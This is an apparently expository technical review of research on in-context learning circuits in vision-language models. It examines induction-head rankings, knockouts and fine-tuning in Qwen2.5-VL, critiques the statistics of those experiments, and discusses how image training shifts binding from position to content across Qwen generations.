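In the testbed, Huang and colleagues added layers or heads while keeping the training data the same. Released models of different sizes also differ in many other ways. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has wider layers with more heads than the 3B model, but its language model has fewer layers (28 versus 36). It also started from a different text model, which had learned more about language and arithmetic before it saw any images.

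These advantages can raise a benchmark score without improving how the model uses examples. A model that reads digits and multiplies more accurately will do better on operator induction, even if it is no better at inferring the operation. Zong and colleagues therefore also measure accuracy without examples, and calculate how far it rises as they add them. Huang and colleagues report one accuracy per task, which doesn't separate these advantages from better use of examples.

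Size does not appear to be the main influence on the scores in the table. IDEFICS-9B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are similar in size, but IDEFICS-9B scores 23 points higher on CLEVR and 59 points lower on Matching-MI. Whatever causes those differences, perhaps training data or formatting, has a much larger effect than the increase from 3 to 7 billion parameters.

Comparing the scores of released models also doesn't test the prediction directly. In the testbed, larger transformers needed less varied image data to reach a given accuracy, provided that they could already learn in context from text. To test that claim, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on image data of varying diversity and measure how much variety each size needs. Higher scores for larger released models are consistent with the claim, but they would be unsurprising even if it were false.

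### Slightly stronger heads in the larger model

The earlier version of the paper tested the second prediction by comparing head strengths in the two Qwen models on prompts from Open-MI. The strongest previous-token head scored 0.105 in the 3B model and 0.127 in the 7B model, and the strongest induction head scored 0.009 and 0.011. Huang and colleagues also matched the ten strongest heads of each kind by rank. The median increase in strength from the 3B to the 7B model was 30.9% for induction heads but only 2.3% for previous-token heads, and the second, third and fourth previous-token heads were weaker in the 7B model.

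Huang and colleagues conclude that the positive correlation between accuracy and circuit strength "transfers to real models". The testbed correlations came from many runs, but this one comes from only two models, and with two models any two quantities that differ in the same direction are perfectly correlated. The larger model is also wider and has learned more words, and both would correlate with accuracy just as well.

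The induction increase is also tiny in absolute terms, at about 0.002 of a head's attention, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much the larger model's behavior should change. The increase may still matter, because the scores average over long prompts in which most tokens are parts of images.

### The same previous-token heads before and after image training

To test for inherited heads, Huang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-3B with its text-only counterpart, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each model has 36 layers of 16 heads, 576 in total, so each head in one corresponds to exactly one head in the other.

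They ranked the heads of the vision-language model on 16 Open-MI prompts with images. For the text model, they used 50 prompts with the same structure but replaced each example image with the real name of its object. They then scored every head in both models and ranked them separately. These were the five strongest previous-token heads, with layers numbered from 0 to 35:

| Rank | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
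|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layer 19, head 11 | Layer 1, head 1 |
| 2 | Layer 19, head 1 | Layer 19, head 11 |
| 3 | Layer 31, head 9 | Layer 28, head 2 |
| 4 | Layer 1, head 1 | Layer 23, head 15 |
| 5 | Layer 2, head 13 | Layer 31, head 9 |

Three heads are in both lists. Four of the vision-language model's top five heads are among the text model's top ten, and seven of its top ten are among the text model's top 20. Huang and colleagues conclude that the vision-language model "inherits the existing language-side circuit and uses it".

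Both these overlaps are for previous-token heads only. The appendix doesn't give an equivalent figure for induction heads, the half of the circuit that should change according to the testbed results. The ranking also can't show that the model uses the heads, which has to be tested with knockouts.

If the two rankings were unrelated, very few heads would match. Each of the top five would have a 10 in 576 chance of being in the other model's top ten, and each of the top ten would have a 20 in 576 chance of being in its top 20:

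expected overlap, top 5 in top 10 = 5 · 10/576 ≈ 0.09 heads

expected overlap, top 10 in top 20 = 10 · 20/576 ≈ 0.35 heads

The observed overlaps were four and seven. The probability of getting four or more matches by chance in the first comparison is about one in four million.

### Why chance is the wrong comparison

We should expect the two rankings to be related. *A failure of Imagination* explains that the language model in Qwen2.5-VL starts as the Qwen2.5 text model, and the developers then train it together with the image encoder and projector. Without that training, the two models would have the same top five and top ten heads on the same prompts. We therefore compare the rankings with complete agreement to see how much training changed them. Three of Qwen2.5-VL's top ten heads are now outside the text model's top 20.

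Even that number doesn't isolate the effect of image training, because Huang and colleagues changed the prompts as well as the model. A head may drop in the ranking because its weights changed, or because it behaves differently when most of the prompt is image tokens. The vision-language model had only 16 prompts, so sampling may also have affected the ranking. And if Qwen2.5-VL started from the base version of Qwen2.5 instead of the instruction-tuned one, some of the difference comes from the text model's later training.

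A few more rankings would separate these possibilities. Running both models on the same text prompts would show the effect of training alone. Running the vision-language model on the text and image versions of each prompt would show the effect of the input. Ranking one model's heads on two different sets of prompts would show how much agreement to expect when only the sample changes.

The result indicates that image training didn't completely reorganize the previous-token heads, even though it involved trillions of tokens and left the language model free to change. Tests of behavior are consistent with this. *A failure of Imagination* compared text models from the Qwen2.5 and Mistral families with their vision-language counterparts on counting shapes from lists of line coordinates, and each pair performed about equally. Zong and colleagues found that three vision-language models could still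 learn ordinary text tasks from examples, as their text backbones could.

But this kind of inheritance isn't specific to the induction circuit. Heads that attend to punctuation or to the first token of the prompt would probably also stay at the same positions in the model, because fine-tuning tends to leave much of a model intact. To support the testbed's account in particular, the researchers would have to show that the copying heads changed less than other heads in the same layers, or changed differently.

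### What the scores mean when an image is many tokens

In the testbed, the position just before a label holds the image. Each example in a VL-ICL prompt has an image, a question and an answer, so the position just before the answer holds part of the question.

PHStrength also averages over the hundreds of tokens that an image may take up. Inside an image, the previous token is usually the patch to the left, but at the start of a row it is the last patch of the row above. A head could score high because it tracks nearby parts of a picture, which has little to do with marking labels.

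The average can also hide a strong head. Suppose a prompt has 100 text tokens and three images of 256 tokens each. A head that gave 0.9 of its attention to the previous token in the text, and none to it inside the images, would score 90/868, or about 0.10. That is close to the score of the strongest head in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The measure can't distinguish a head that is excellent on text from one that is mediocre everywhere, so the low scores don't show that the model lacks good previous-token heads.

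The induction measure changed more. In the earlier version, Huang and colleagues averaged each token's attention to positions right after an earlier occurrence of the same token. This is close to the usual definition for text, but two photographs of the same object rarely contain identical image tokens, so the measure can't detect a match between them.

In the later version, IndStrength is the last token's average attention to the answer tokens in the prompt. This is closer to the task, since a model that copies a name has to get it from the prompt. But it doesn't measure whether the model finds the matching example, which is the step that makes the testbed's circuit an induction circuit.

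A head could score well on this measure without using the photographs. The same wording comes before every answer, so an ordinary text induction head could match that wording and attend to both names equally. Such a head would help the model answer with a name from the prompt, but not choose the right one. Subtracting the attention to the wrong name from the attention to the right one, as Singh and colleagues did in their small transformers, would remove this ambiguity.

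### Previous-token heads in the second half of the model

Three of the five strongest previous-token heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B are in layers 19 and 31, which is surprisingly late. In the standard circuit, a previous-token head has to come before the induction head that uses its output. By the earlier version's measure, eight of the model's ten strongest induction heads were in layers 3 to 17. Of the top five previous-token heads, only the two in layers 1 and 2 come early enough to supply those eight.

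The images probably don't explain the late heads, because the text model's top five includes four heads from layer 19 or later, two of which are also in the vision-language model's list. More likely, large language models use the previous token for several purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word or following local grammar, and PHStrength doesn't distinguish these from the marking step. This problem doesn't arise in two-layer transformers, because a previous-token head in the first layer is always early enough to supply the second.

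The late heads could still pass information to induction heads in later layers, and the newer induction measure may well select different heads from the old one. Researchers could test the first possibility by removing head 11 of layer 19 and measuring whether any later head stops attending to the right answer, much as Fittschen and colleagues did in their small text model. Without such a test, the overlap shows that heads with a similar attention pattern persisted through image training, but not that they belong to one circuit.

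### Models that learn from images and text together

Qwen2.5-VL learned language first and images second, like the transformers in the testbed's main experiments. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about models that train on both from the start. In the testbed, doing so reversed the asymmetry between the modalities.

A model of that kind has no text-only ancestor to compare its heads with. Researchers would need snapshots from throughout its training to see when the copying heads formed and whether they worked first on words, images or both. They would also need to vary where the labels appear in the training data, because token order may have caused the reversal in the testbed.

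## Knocking out and fine-tuning the induction heads of Qwen2.5-VL

Ranking heads by attention can't show that a model uses them, so Huang and colleagues removed some of the top-ranked heads from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and measured its accuracy on Open-MI, where the model names a photographed object based on examples with invented names. They then fine-tuned the model on the same task and tracked the heads as the model improved.

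### Zeroing one head's slice

In each layer, the model concatenates the outputs of its 16 heads into one vector, and a matrix, the output projection, maps it into the residual stream. If each head's output has d numbers, head h (counting from zero) fills positions hd to (h + 1)d − 1 of the vector. To remove a head, Huang and colleagues set its slice to zero just before the projection. The head still computes its attention weights but adds nothing to the residual stream. Sabry and Belz removed heads from their text models in the same way.

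Huang and colleagues removed the five strongest previous-token heads, the five strongest induction heads, and then all ten, from a model with 576 heads. They tested each version on 50 held-out queries. The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard measure of uncertainty for a proportion, and assume that each accuracy comes from 50 answers.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
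| None | 0.74 | 0.60 to 0.84 |
| Five previous-token heads | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Five induction heads | 0.58 | 0.44 to 0.71 |
| All ten | 0.56 | 0.42 to 0.69 |
| Guessing between the two names | 0.50 | |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the induction heads are "causally responsible" for in-context learning with images and that removing them "collapses performance to near random". They also say the induction heads matter more than the previous-token heads, as in the testbed.

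Removing all ten heads lowered accuracy barely more than removing the induction heads alone. This fits the standard circuit, in which previous-token heads provide input to the induction heads and so should matter little once the induction heads are gone. But accuracy was already close to 0.50 with only the induction heads removed, which left little room for a further drop, so two unrelated groups of heads could have produced the same numbers.

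### What 50 queries can establish

The intact model answered 37 of the 50 queries correctly, and the model without its induction heads answered 29. A simple test treats these as two separate samples. Together they contain 66 correct answers out of 100, so

standard error = √(0.66 · 0.34 · (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.095

z = (0.74 − 0.58) / 0.095 ≈ 1.7

If the knockout had no effect, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 9% of the time. This is suggestive but misses the usual 5% threshold. The interval for the model after the knockout runs from below chance to 0.71, so the data are compatible with anything from a drop to chance to a small loss.

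The evidence for the other comparisons is weaker. Removing the previous-token heads gives a z of about 1.0. The difference between the two knockouts, which is the basis for saying that induction heads matter more, has a z of about 0.7.

If every condition used the same 50 queries, as the description suggests, a paired test would be better. It ignores the queries on which both versions of the model were right or both were wrong, and counts only those where the answer changed. The knockout cost eight correct answers on balance, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed in each direction:

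| Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 11 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 14 | 6 | 0.12 |

The result would therefore be significant if, after the knockout, the model got no more than two of the 13 queries right that the intact model got wrong. A model that guessed on every query would get about six or seven of those 13 right, so a real collapse into guessing could produce a less significant result than a milder, more consistent loss. Huang and colleagues report only the four accuracies, which can't distinguish these cases.

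A larger sample would also help. Zong and colleagues provide 200 test questions for Open-MI, and the same two accuracies on all 200 would give a z-score of about 3.4.

The accuracy of 0.65 is also puzzling, because 50 queries marked right or wrong can't produce it. Getting 32 right gives 0.64, and getting 33 right gives 0.66. The figure may be an average of two runs, a result from a different number of queries, or a misprint.

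The starting accuracy is also higher than expected. In the comparison of model sizes, the same intact model scored 58.75% on Open-MI, almost exactly what it scored here after losing its induction heads. The two tests may have used different numbers of examples or different scoring, or the 50 queries may have been unusually easy. Whatever the reason, a score of 0.58 on this task does not by itself show that a circuit is broken.

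### The missing controls

Huang and colleagues report no random-head control for Qwen. They also don't report whether the damaged model could still do anything else, such as name an ordinary object in a photograph. The drop could therefore come from losing any five heads, or from general damage to the model's vision or language abilities.

The first possibility seems unlikely. In *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) suppressed heads in six models, including Qwen2.5-VL-3B, by multiplying their outputs by a factor such as 0.001. They chose the heads whose outputs best predicted which kind of reasoning a question required, and compared them with random heads. Suppressing up to 10% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's heads (about 58) at random had little effect on the abilities they plotted. With 10% suppressed, a language model acting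 as judge accepted 85.3% of the answers to inference questions when the heads were random, and 1.3% when they were the heads selected for inference.

Suppressing five random heads would therefore probably leave Open-MI accuracy close to 0.74. But suppressing random heads did harm at least one ability, and the judge accepted 63.4% of the answers to questions about choosing between alternatives. Also, none of these questions asked the model to learn a new name from example photographs, which may be a more fragile skill.

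Comparing against a single random set of heads would not be enough to settle this, because the result could depend heavily on which set was drawn. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) compared selected sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B with many random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. In one test, which redirects the heads' attention to a chosen part of an image, single random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, and no selected set did better than its random counterparts.

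In their other test, which is closer to a knockout, Kadir and Sonntag blocked the heads from attending to the image and compared the damage on a relevant image with the damage on an unrelated one. Random sets of heads consistently scored close to zero, while two selected sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, higher than all 250 random sets. Kadir and Sonntag also tried sets they expected to cause general damage, such as whole layers, and none scored above 0.025.

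They chose the two successful sets of heads by how strongly the question's words attended to the relevant part of the image. When they ranked heads by attention from the prompt's last token instead, the resulting sets did no more damage than random ones. Huang and colleagues also used attention from the last token to choose their induction heads, so this result is a good reason to run the control. It isn't direct evidence against their heads, because those attend to answer words rather than image regions.

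Larger experiments are feasible. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) describes knockouts in SpiritLM, a speech and text model, with 4,000 prompts per condition. That brings the standard error below one percentage point, compared with about seven for 50 queries. Removing the heads that scored highest for induction greatly reduced in-context learning, while removing a comparison group of heads that attended to non-matching parts of the prompt slightly improved it.

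### Whether the removed heads are function-vector heads

Even with a good random-head control, the five heads might matter for something other than induction. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in text models, much of the damage from removing induction heads came from heads that were also function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) extends the search for these heads to vision-language models such as Flamingo.

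Huang and colleagues selected heads in a way that makes this confusion more likely. They ranked heads by how much the last token attends to the answers in real Open-MI prompts, whereas the usual induction test uses repeated random tokens, which contain no task to summarize. A head that computes what kind of answer the examples call for would probably also attend to the answers.

A summary of the task may not be enough to solve Open-MI. Function vectors are averages over many prompts, so if the names and objects change from prompt to prompt, the average can carry the instruction "answer with one of the invented names" but not which name belongs to which object. A model that loses that instruction should stop using the names, while one that loses the ability to match names to objects should pick the wrong name.

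Repeating the knockout with Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion rule, which spares the best function-vector heads, would test this directly. If accuracy still fell, the case for induction would be much stronger.

### Forgetting the names and mixing them up

Huang and colleagues say the result mirrors the testbed, but the two models seem to fail in different ways. Without its induction head, the small transformer scored 0.062, apparently because it had stopped using the labels in the prompt.

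Qwen can answer with any word in its vocabulary, so a score of 0.58 means that at least 58% of its answers were names from the prompt. If the model was mostly guessing, nearly all its answers were names from the prompt, because guessing gives a success rate near one half only when the choice is between two names.

Assuming, as before, that Qwen guesses between the two names when it doesn't find the matching example, the intact model found the match in an estimated 48% of queries. That fell to 30% without the previous-token heads, 16% without the induction heads, and 12% without either set.

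The knockout may have removed most of the model's ability to choose between the names but left its ability to copy one of them. That would be surprising, because the measure used to pick the heads doesn't distinguish the right name from the wrong one. Perhaps other heads can copy a name, but the removed heads carried the information about which one to copy. The small transformer had few other heads that could compensate.

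The scoring could also explain the difference. If Huang and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the two names, Qwen's score could not have fallen much below 0.50, however badly the knockout damaged the model. They report how often Qwen predicts a name from the prompt (context-label accuracy, or CLA) during fine-tuning, but not for the knockouts. CLA for the knockouts would show whether the scoring explains the difference.

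Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, similarly distinguish two kinds of error in larger Qwen2.5-VL models and Gemma 3. In their task, a model has to find the odd object in a picture, and the examples show whether to go by color or shape. Naming a shape when the examples call for a color is an error in identifying the task, while naming the wrong shape when they call for a shape is an error in applying it. Qwen's errors after the knockout would be closer to the second kind.

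Wang and Li also found that in the models' middle layers, the answer in each example attends most to the relevant object in its own picture. The last token of the prompt barely attends to those answers until later layers. If Open-MI works the same way, the model links each name to its object well before the last token attends to the names. Heads chosen by the last token's attention would then collect the result, while other heads would do much of the matching.

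### Removing every induction head from text-only Qwen2.5

The text models that Qwen2.5-VL descends from have been tested more thoroughly. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* covers Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and its task also requires a model to choose which of several things to copy.

The experimenters arranged a few random tokens in several fixed orders, such as a b c, b c a and c b a, and then repeated these chunks in a shuffled sequence. In the second chunk c is followed by a, and in the third by b. A head that matches only c will find both continuations, so picking the relevant one also requires the tokens before c. The main sequences used eight tokens in four orders, each appearing eight times, for a total of 256 tokens. A harder version also grouped the chunks into larger repeating patterns.

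Removing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance, while removing equal numbers of other heads had little or no effect. The three-billion-parameter model did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance. These results are averages over 32 sequences, but each sequence contains many predictions, so they are less noisy than results from 50 single answers.

This makes it more plausible that Qwen2.5-VL-3B needs its induction heads, since its backbone is the same size and from the same family. But the experimenters removed every induction head they found, while Huang and colleagues removed five. The experimenters also chose random heads without matching layers and did not protect function-vector heads. And a repeated token is an exact copy of the earlier one, while two photographs of the same object differ.

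Another of their experiments may help explain how Qwen2.5-VL fails. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they removed a single previous-token head, head 4 of layer 13, and examined the effect on an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one, but it almost completely lost its preference for those from the right kind of chunk. The previous-token head had apparently been passing along the wider context that the induction head used to select among these tokens.

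More broadly, the experimenters looked for heads whose outputs indicated whether the current chunk was the same as the last one. Removing these "context matching heads" reduced accuracy sharply, and much more than removing the same number of random heads. The same was true in four other models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2.

In these text models, finding possible answers and choosing between them depend on partly separate heads. If the same is true of Qwen2.5-VL, it could lose the ability to match a photograph and still answer with names from the prompt. One could test this by removing candidate heads from earlier layers and measuring whether the last token still attends more to the right name than the wrong one.

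### Fine-tuning on 100 examples

In the testbed, training on the second modality strengthened the induction head while previous-token attention stayed about the same. To look for this in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on Open-MI with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights W frozen and learns a small correction to them:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

B and A are thin matrices, and their shared inner dimension r limits how complicated the correction can be. Huang and colleagues used r = 16 and α = 32, and applied corrections to the query, key, value and output projections of the attention heads. They computed the training loss only on the answer and the token that ends it, and trained for 500 steps on 100 examples, one example per step, so the model saw each about five times.

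Every 25 steps, they tested the model on 16 other examples and measured the same two groups of five heads. The average strength of the induction heads rose with accuracy, while that of the previous-token heads stayed almost flat. CLA stayed at 1.0, meaning the model always answered with a name from the prompt, so accuracy improved only because it chose the right name more often.

The testbed predicts this pattern, and CLA is the most informative part of it. CLA rules out the possibility that fine-tuning only taught the model to answer in the right form, which is a common reason for improvement on such benchmarks. It also supports the assumption that the intact model was choosing between two names in the knockout experiment.

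The measurements are coarse, though, because with 16 test examples, one answer changes accuracy by 6.25 percentage points. A score of 12 out of 16 has a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.90, so the general rise is more trustworthy than any close match between the two curves. Also, two quantities that both rise during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

The induction measure is also a problem here because it can rise when the model attends more to both names. The model already used the names every time, and it needed a stronger preference for the correct one. Huang and colleagues say that fine-tuning sharpens the heads "so that the right in-context label is selected". We can't test that claim with the average, but we could with the difference in attention between the two names.

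LoRA changed only the attention projections, so any improvement had to come through attention, whereas the whole transformer and the projector could change in the testbed's second stage. The fine-tuning also started from a model that had already learned from images on a huge scale, so it can show how such a model gets better at one task, but not how a text model first learned to use images.

### What the ten tracked heads leave out

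Huang and colleagues chose the ten heads before fine-tuning and tracked only those. The other 566 could have changed more, and one with an initially low score might even have become the strongest induction head without appearing in the curves. The average for the five previous-token heads can also stay flat while some get stronger and others weaker. The claim that training "refines rather than rebuilds the circuit" is about the whole model, so testing it requires ranking all the heads again after fine-tuning.

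The claim is plausible. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning strengthened a language model's existing mechanism for tracking entities. But Li and colleagues, who cite that result in their own study of fine-tuning, found that the layers whose attention changes most are often not the most important ones.

One study fine-tuned four text models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. It measured change by comparing each head's attention before and after training. It measured importance by corrupting the input and using gradients to estimate how much each connection between components affected the answer, then keeping the top 400 connections. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, while the changes in attention were spread more evenly.

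Li and colleagues checked their estimates by replacing the signals along those 400 connections with signals from the corrupted input. Performance fell by 79 to 86%. Doing the same to 400 random connections lowered it by 44 to 67%, averaged over 20 draws, so part of the loss was not specific to the selected connections.

They also compared the important heads with the induction heads. The largest overlap was in GPT-2 small on a set of conversational questions, where they list 24 induction heads, 109 important heads and an overlap of 16.66%. They calculate overlap as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either, which gives 19 shared heads. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 18 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. For Llama-2-7B on the same questions, the overlap works out to 12 heads, compared with about 13 or 14 expected by chance. So in these two cases, induction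 heads were no more likely than other heads to be important.

These results are compatible with the ones for Qwen2.5-VL. Li and colleagues updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, compared change and importance by layer rather than by head, and used tasks that don't depend on copying a made-up name from an example. Open-MI does depend on this copying, so induction heads are much more likely to matter there. But Li and colleagues' results mean that a rising induction score can't be used as evidence that the heads caused the improvement.

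An intervention during training could provide that evidence. Li and colleagues froze the components that two tasks shared and fine-tuned the rest of the model, though for a different purpose. Huang and colleagues could freeze the five induction heads and apply LoRA to all the others. If accuracy still rose as much, the sharpening of those five heads would be a side effect of the training or one of several ways to improve. If most of the gain disappeared, and freezing five random heads from the same layers made no difference, the improvement would depend on the induction heads.

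## Binding by position or by content, from a 12-layer model to the Qwen family

Huang and colleagues found a mechanism in a small model and then looked for it in a large one. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with an unexplained result in released models. On a retrieval task without images, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B answered 76.0% of questions correctly, while its language backbone, Qwen3-8B, answered 62.6% correctly. Training on images had apparently made the model better at using text. Buzeta and colleagues reproduced the effect in a 12-layer transformer, worked out what had changed inside it, and then looked for the same change in three generations of Qwen.

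The change they describe is in binding, which means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which object.

### The puzzle in the released models

The retrieval task comes in two versions. In the easier one, a long text says where many people live, and the model has to name one person's city. In the harder one, the text also says which food each person likes, and the question names only the food. For example, to answer "Where does the person who likes oranges live?", the model has to find that John likes oranges and then that John lives in Mumbai.

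Buzeta and colleagues generated ten texts at each length, with up to 400 people, and asked about every person in each text. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

| Generation | One lookup, text model | One lookup, vision-language model | Two lookups, text model | Two lookups, vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 30.6 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 96.6 | 97.7 | 34.5 | 39.9 |
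| Qwen3 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 48.2 | 63.5 |

On the harder version, where standard errors are 1.4 to 2.0 points, the Qwen3 gap is clear, the Qwen2.5 gap is modest, and the Qwen2 models are tied. The headline figures of 76.0% and 62.6% aren't among these averages and may come from a different range of lengths, but the gap between them is about the same size.

### Colored shapes in a 12-layer transformer

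The small model's task also takes two lookups. A prompt might contain:

- a context: red circle, green triangle, blue star
- a list of labels: triangle is item 29, circle is item 25, star is item 20
- a question: green

The model has to connect green to the triangle and the triangle to item 29. In the image version, vectors from a frozen image encoder replace the context, while the labels and the question remain text.

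Buzeta and colleagues trained the transformer on text, then on images, then on a mixture of 20% images and 80% text, and finally on text alone with many more colors and shapes. They say that no training prompt had more than eight objects. They then tested the model on text prompts with up to 32. These are the average accuracies on prompts with more than eight objects:

| Training | Accuracy | Standard error |
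|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% | 4.0 |
| Text with noise tokens | 57.5% | 6.8 |
| Text and images | 69.5% | 3.3 |
| Text and images, then noise tokens | 83.6% | 2.1 |

The noise tokens are a control for length. An image can take up 196 tokens, so image training exposes the model to position numbers that never occur in short text prompts. To do the same for a text model, Buzeta and colleagues put 100 meaningless tokens between neighboring pairs and stopped the model from attending to them. This helped a lot, but less than image training did, so they conclude that images contribute something besides length.

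The order of training weakens this comparison. According to the paper's appendix, image training started from the model that had already been trained with noise tokens. The gain from image training is therefore 12 points, from 57.5% to 69.5%, not the 32 points from 37.2%. If the two averages are treated as independent, 12 points is only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference.

Before and during image training, the model was also trained on a simpler task, naming the shape that went with a color or the color that went with a shape. This task rewards linking color and shape directly, so it could have changed the model's binding without any images. A good control would be a text model given the noise tokens, the simpler task and the same amount of extra training, but no images. Buzeta and colleagues don't report such a control.

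### How an interchange intervention separates position from content

A model can bind by position, using a label such as "the second pair", or by content, using the word itself. Both give the right answer on an ordinary prompt, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Buzeta and colleagues used a test from *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) that copies part of the model's internal state from one prompt into another.

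Suppose the first prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The experimenter runs the model on the second prompt, saves the vector at the last token in some layer, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes the first prompt. The answer then depends on what the vector carried:

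| Information in the vector | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Position: the second pair | jam |
| Content: Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

Models need a third method, the pointer, because a token can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the token "Tim" comes too early to store anything about tea, so a model asked who loves tea can't search for a name marked "tea".

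Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked that this signal was a pointer and not the answer itself. They changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that did not appear in the first prompt. Inserting the vector from the layer just before retrieval did not make the model output "cod", but inserting the vector from the next layer did.

In the main test, nine text models with 2 to 72 billion parameters mixed all three methods. In a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with 20 groups of words in the prompt, position dominated at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions but came from groups close to the one that position predicted, so the positional signal was still present but less precise.

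They captured this with a simple formula for the score of group i:

score(i) = w · N(i; p, σ²) + c · [i = content match] + r · [i = pointer match]

N is a bell curve centered on the position p, with a width σ that depends on p. Each bracket equals one if its condition holds and zero otherwise, and the weights c and r depend on where the match is in the list. This formula's predictions scored about 0.95 for similarity to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating every group as equally likely.

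When Buzeta and colleagues ran the test on their small transformers, all four text-only models bound by position. In all 11 runs that trained successfully, the image-trained models bound by content, even on text prompts. The models trained with noise tokens but no images relied mainly on position.

They argue that content binding works at any length, while counting fails on lists longer than those in training. This fits the small model, but content binding has limits in larger ones. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences between the facts, the two-billion-parameter Gemma model relied less on content and slightly more on position.

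### One positional circuit and two that use content

Buzeta and colleagues traced how the small models answer a question such as "green" in the example above.

The **positional circuit** links "green" to "triangle" through their shared position in the context, so the model never stores the fact that the triangle is green. The question token attends to "green" in the context and copies its position, pair 2. Separately, each shape in the label list attends to the same shape in the context and copies that position, so "triangle" also gets a 2. Item 29 copies the 2 from the triangle just before it, and the last token attends to an item marked 2.

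In the color-based circuit, the triangle in the context first copies "green" from the token before it. The triangle in the label list then copies "green" from that triangle, and item 29 copies it in turn. The last token attends to whichever item is marked "green".

The **shape-based circuit** starts the same way, with a triangle marked "green" in the context. The question token attends to that mark and copies "triangle". Each item is marked with the shape before it, and the last token attends to the item marked "triangle". Marking each item with the preceding shape and then matching that mark is the induction circuit again.

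To test these accounts, Buzeta and colleagues blocked attention between particular tokens and measured the drop in accuracy, where 1.00 would be a drop from 100% to zero. These are the results for one example of each circuit:

| Blocked attention | Positional | Color-based | Shape-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a context shape to its color | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| From the question to the same color in the context | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
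| From the question to the context shape | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| From a listed shape to the same shape in the context | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| From an item to the shape before it | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Which content-based circuit developed depended on both the image encoder and the random seed. With ViT-B/16, all three successful runs produced the shape-based circuit. With the other two encoders, ResNet-152 and DINOv3, three seeds produced the color-based circuit and the fourth produced the shape-based one. A researcher who looked for only one of these circuits in a large model could therefore miss content binding that uses the other.

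The full set of knockouts also complicates the color-based account. At the end of training, blocking attention from the question to the same color in the context lowered accuracy by 0.66 to 0.97 in five of the six color-based models. Before the final round of text-only training, it had lowered accuracy by at most 0.21 in the same five. The positional circuit depends on this link, but the color-based circuit shouldn't need it, because the last token can get "green" directly from the question. The extra text may have restored part of the positional circuit, although the models still counted as binding by content in the interchange test.

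### Looking for the change in Qwen

Buzeta and colleagues then ran the interchange test on the three Qwen pairs, again using only text. In each model, they chose the layer where the intervention had the largest effect and divided the strength of content binding by that of positional binding. The last column below repeats the accuracy gains on the two-lookup task.

| Generation | Ratio, text model | Ratio, vision-language model | Change in ratio | Accuracy gain, in points |
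|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 1.383 | 1.499 | +0.116 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.218 | 1.282 | +0.064 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3 | 1.819 | 2.463 | +0.644 | 15.3 |

All three ratios moved in the predicted direction, although this would happen one time in eight if each moved up or down independently at random. The result is causal evidence, unlike the attention rankings that Huang and colleagues compared for Qwen2.5-VL.

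But two of the three changes are small. If the ratios compare numbers of answers, content's share of the answers attributed to either method rose from 58% to 60% in Qwen2, from 55% to 56% in Qwen2.5 and from 65% to 71% in Qwen3. Buzeta and colleagues give no standard errors for the ratios, so the changes in Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 could be noise.

All three text models already had ratios above one, so they relied more on content than on position before any image training. The small transformer switched from one method to the other, while the Qwen models at most increased their existing reliance on content.

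The ratios also don't correlate well with accuracy. The ratio rose nearly twice as much in the Qwen2 pair as in the Qwen2.5 pair, but of the two, only the Qwen2.5 pair showed a clear accuracy gain. Among the text models, Qwen2.5 had a lower ratio than Qwen2 but higher accuracy. The evidence that the shift in binding explains the better retrieval therefore comes mostly from the Qwen3 pair.

Near misses could also distort the ratio. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that a blurred positional signal often leads to an answer from a neighboring group, which their method counts as "mixed" rather than positional. If image training only blurred the signal further, fewer answers would match the exact position, and the ratio could rise without any increase in content binding. Reporting the mixed answers for each pair would show whether this happened.

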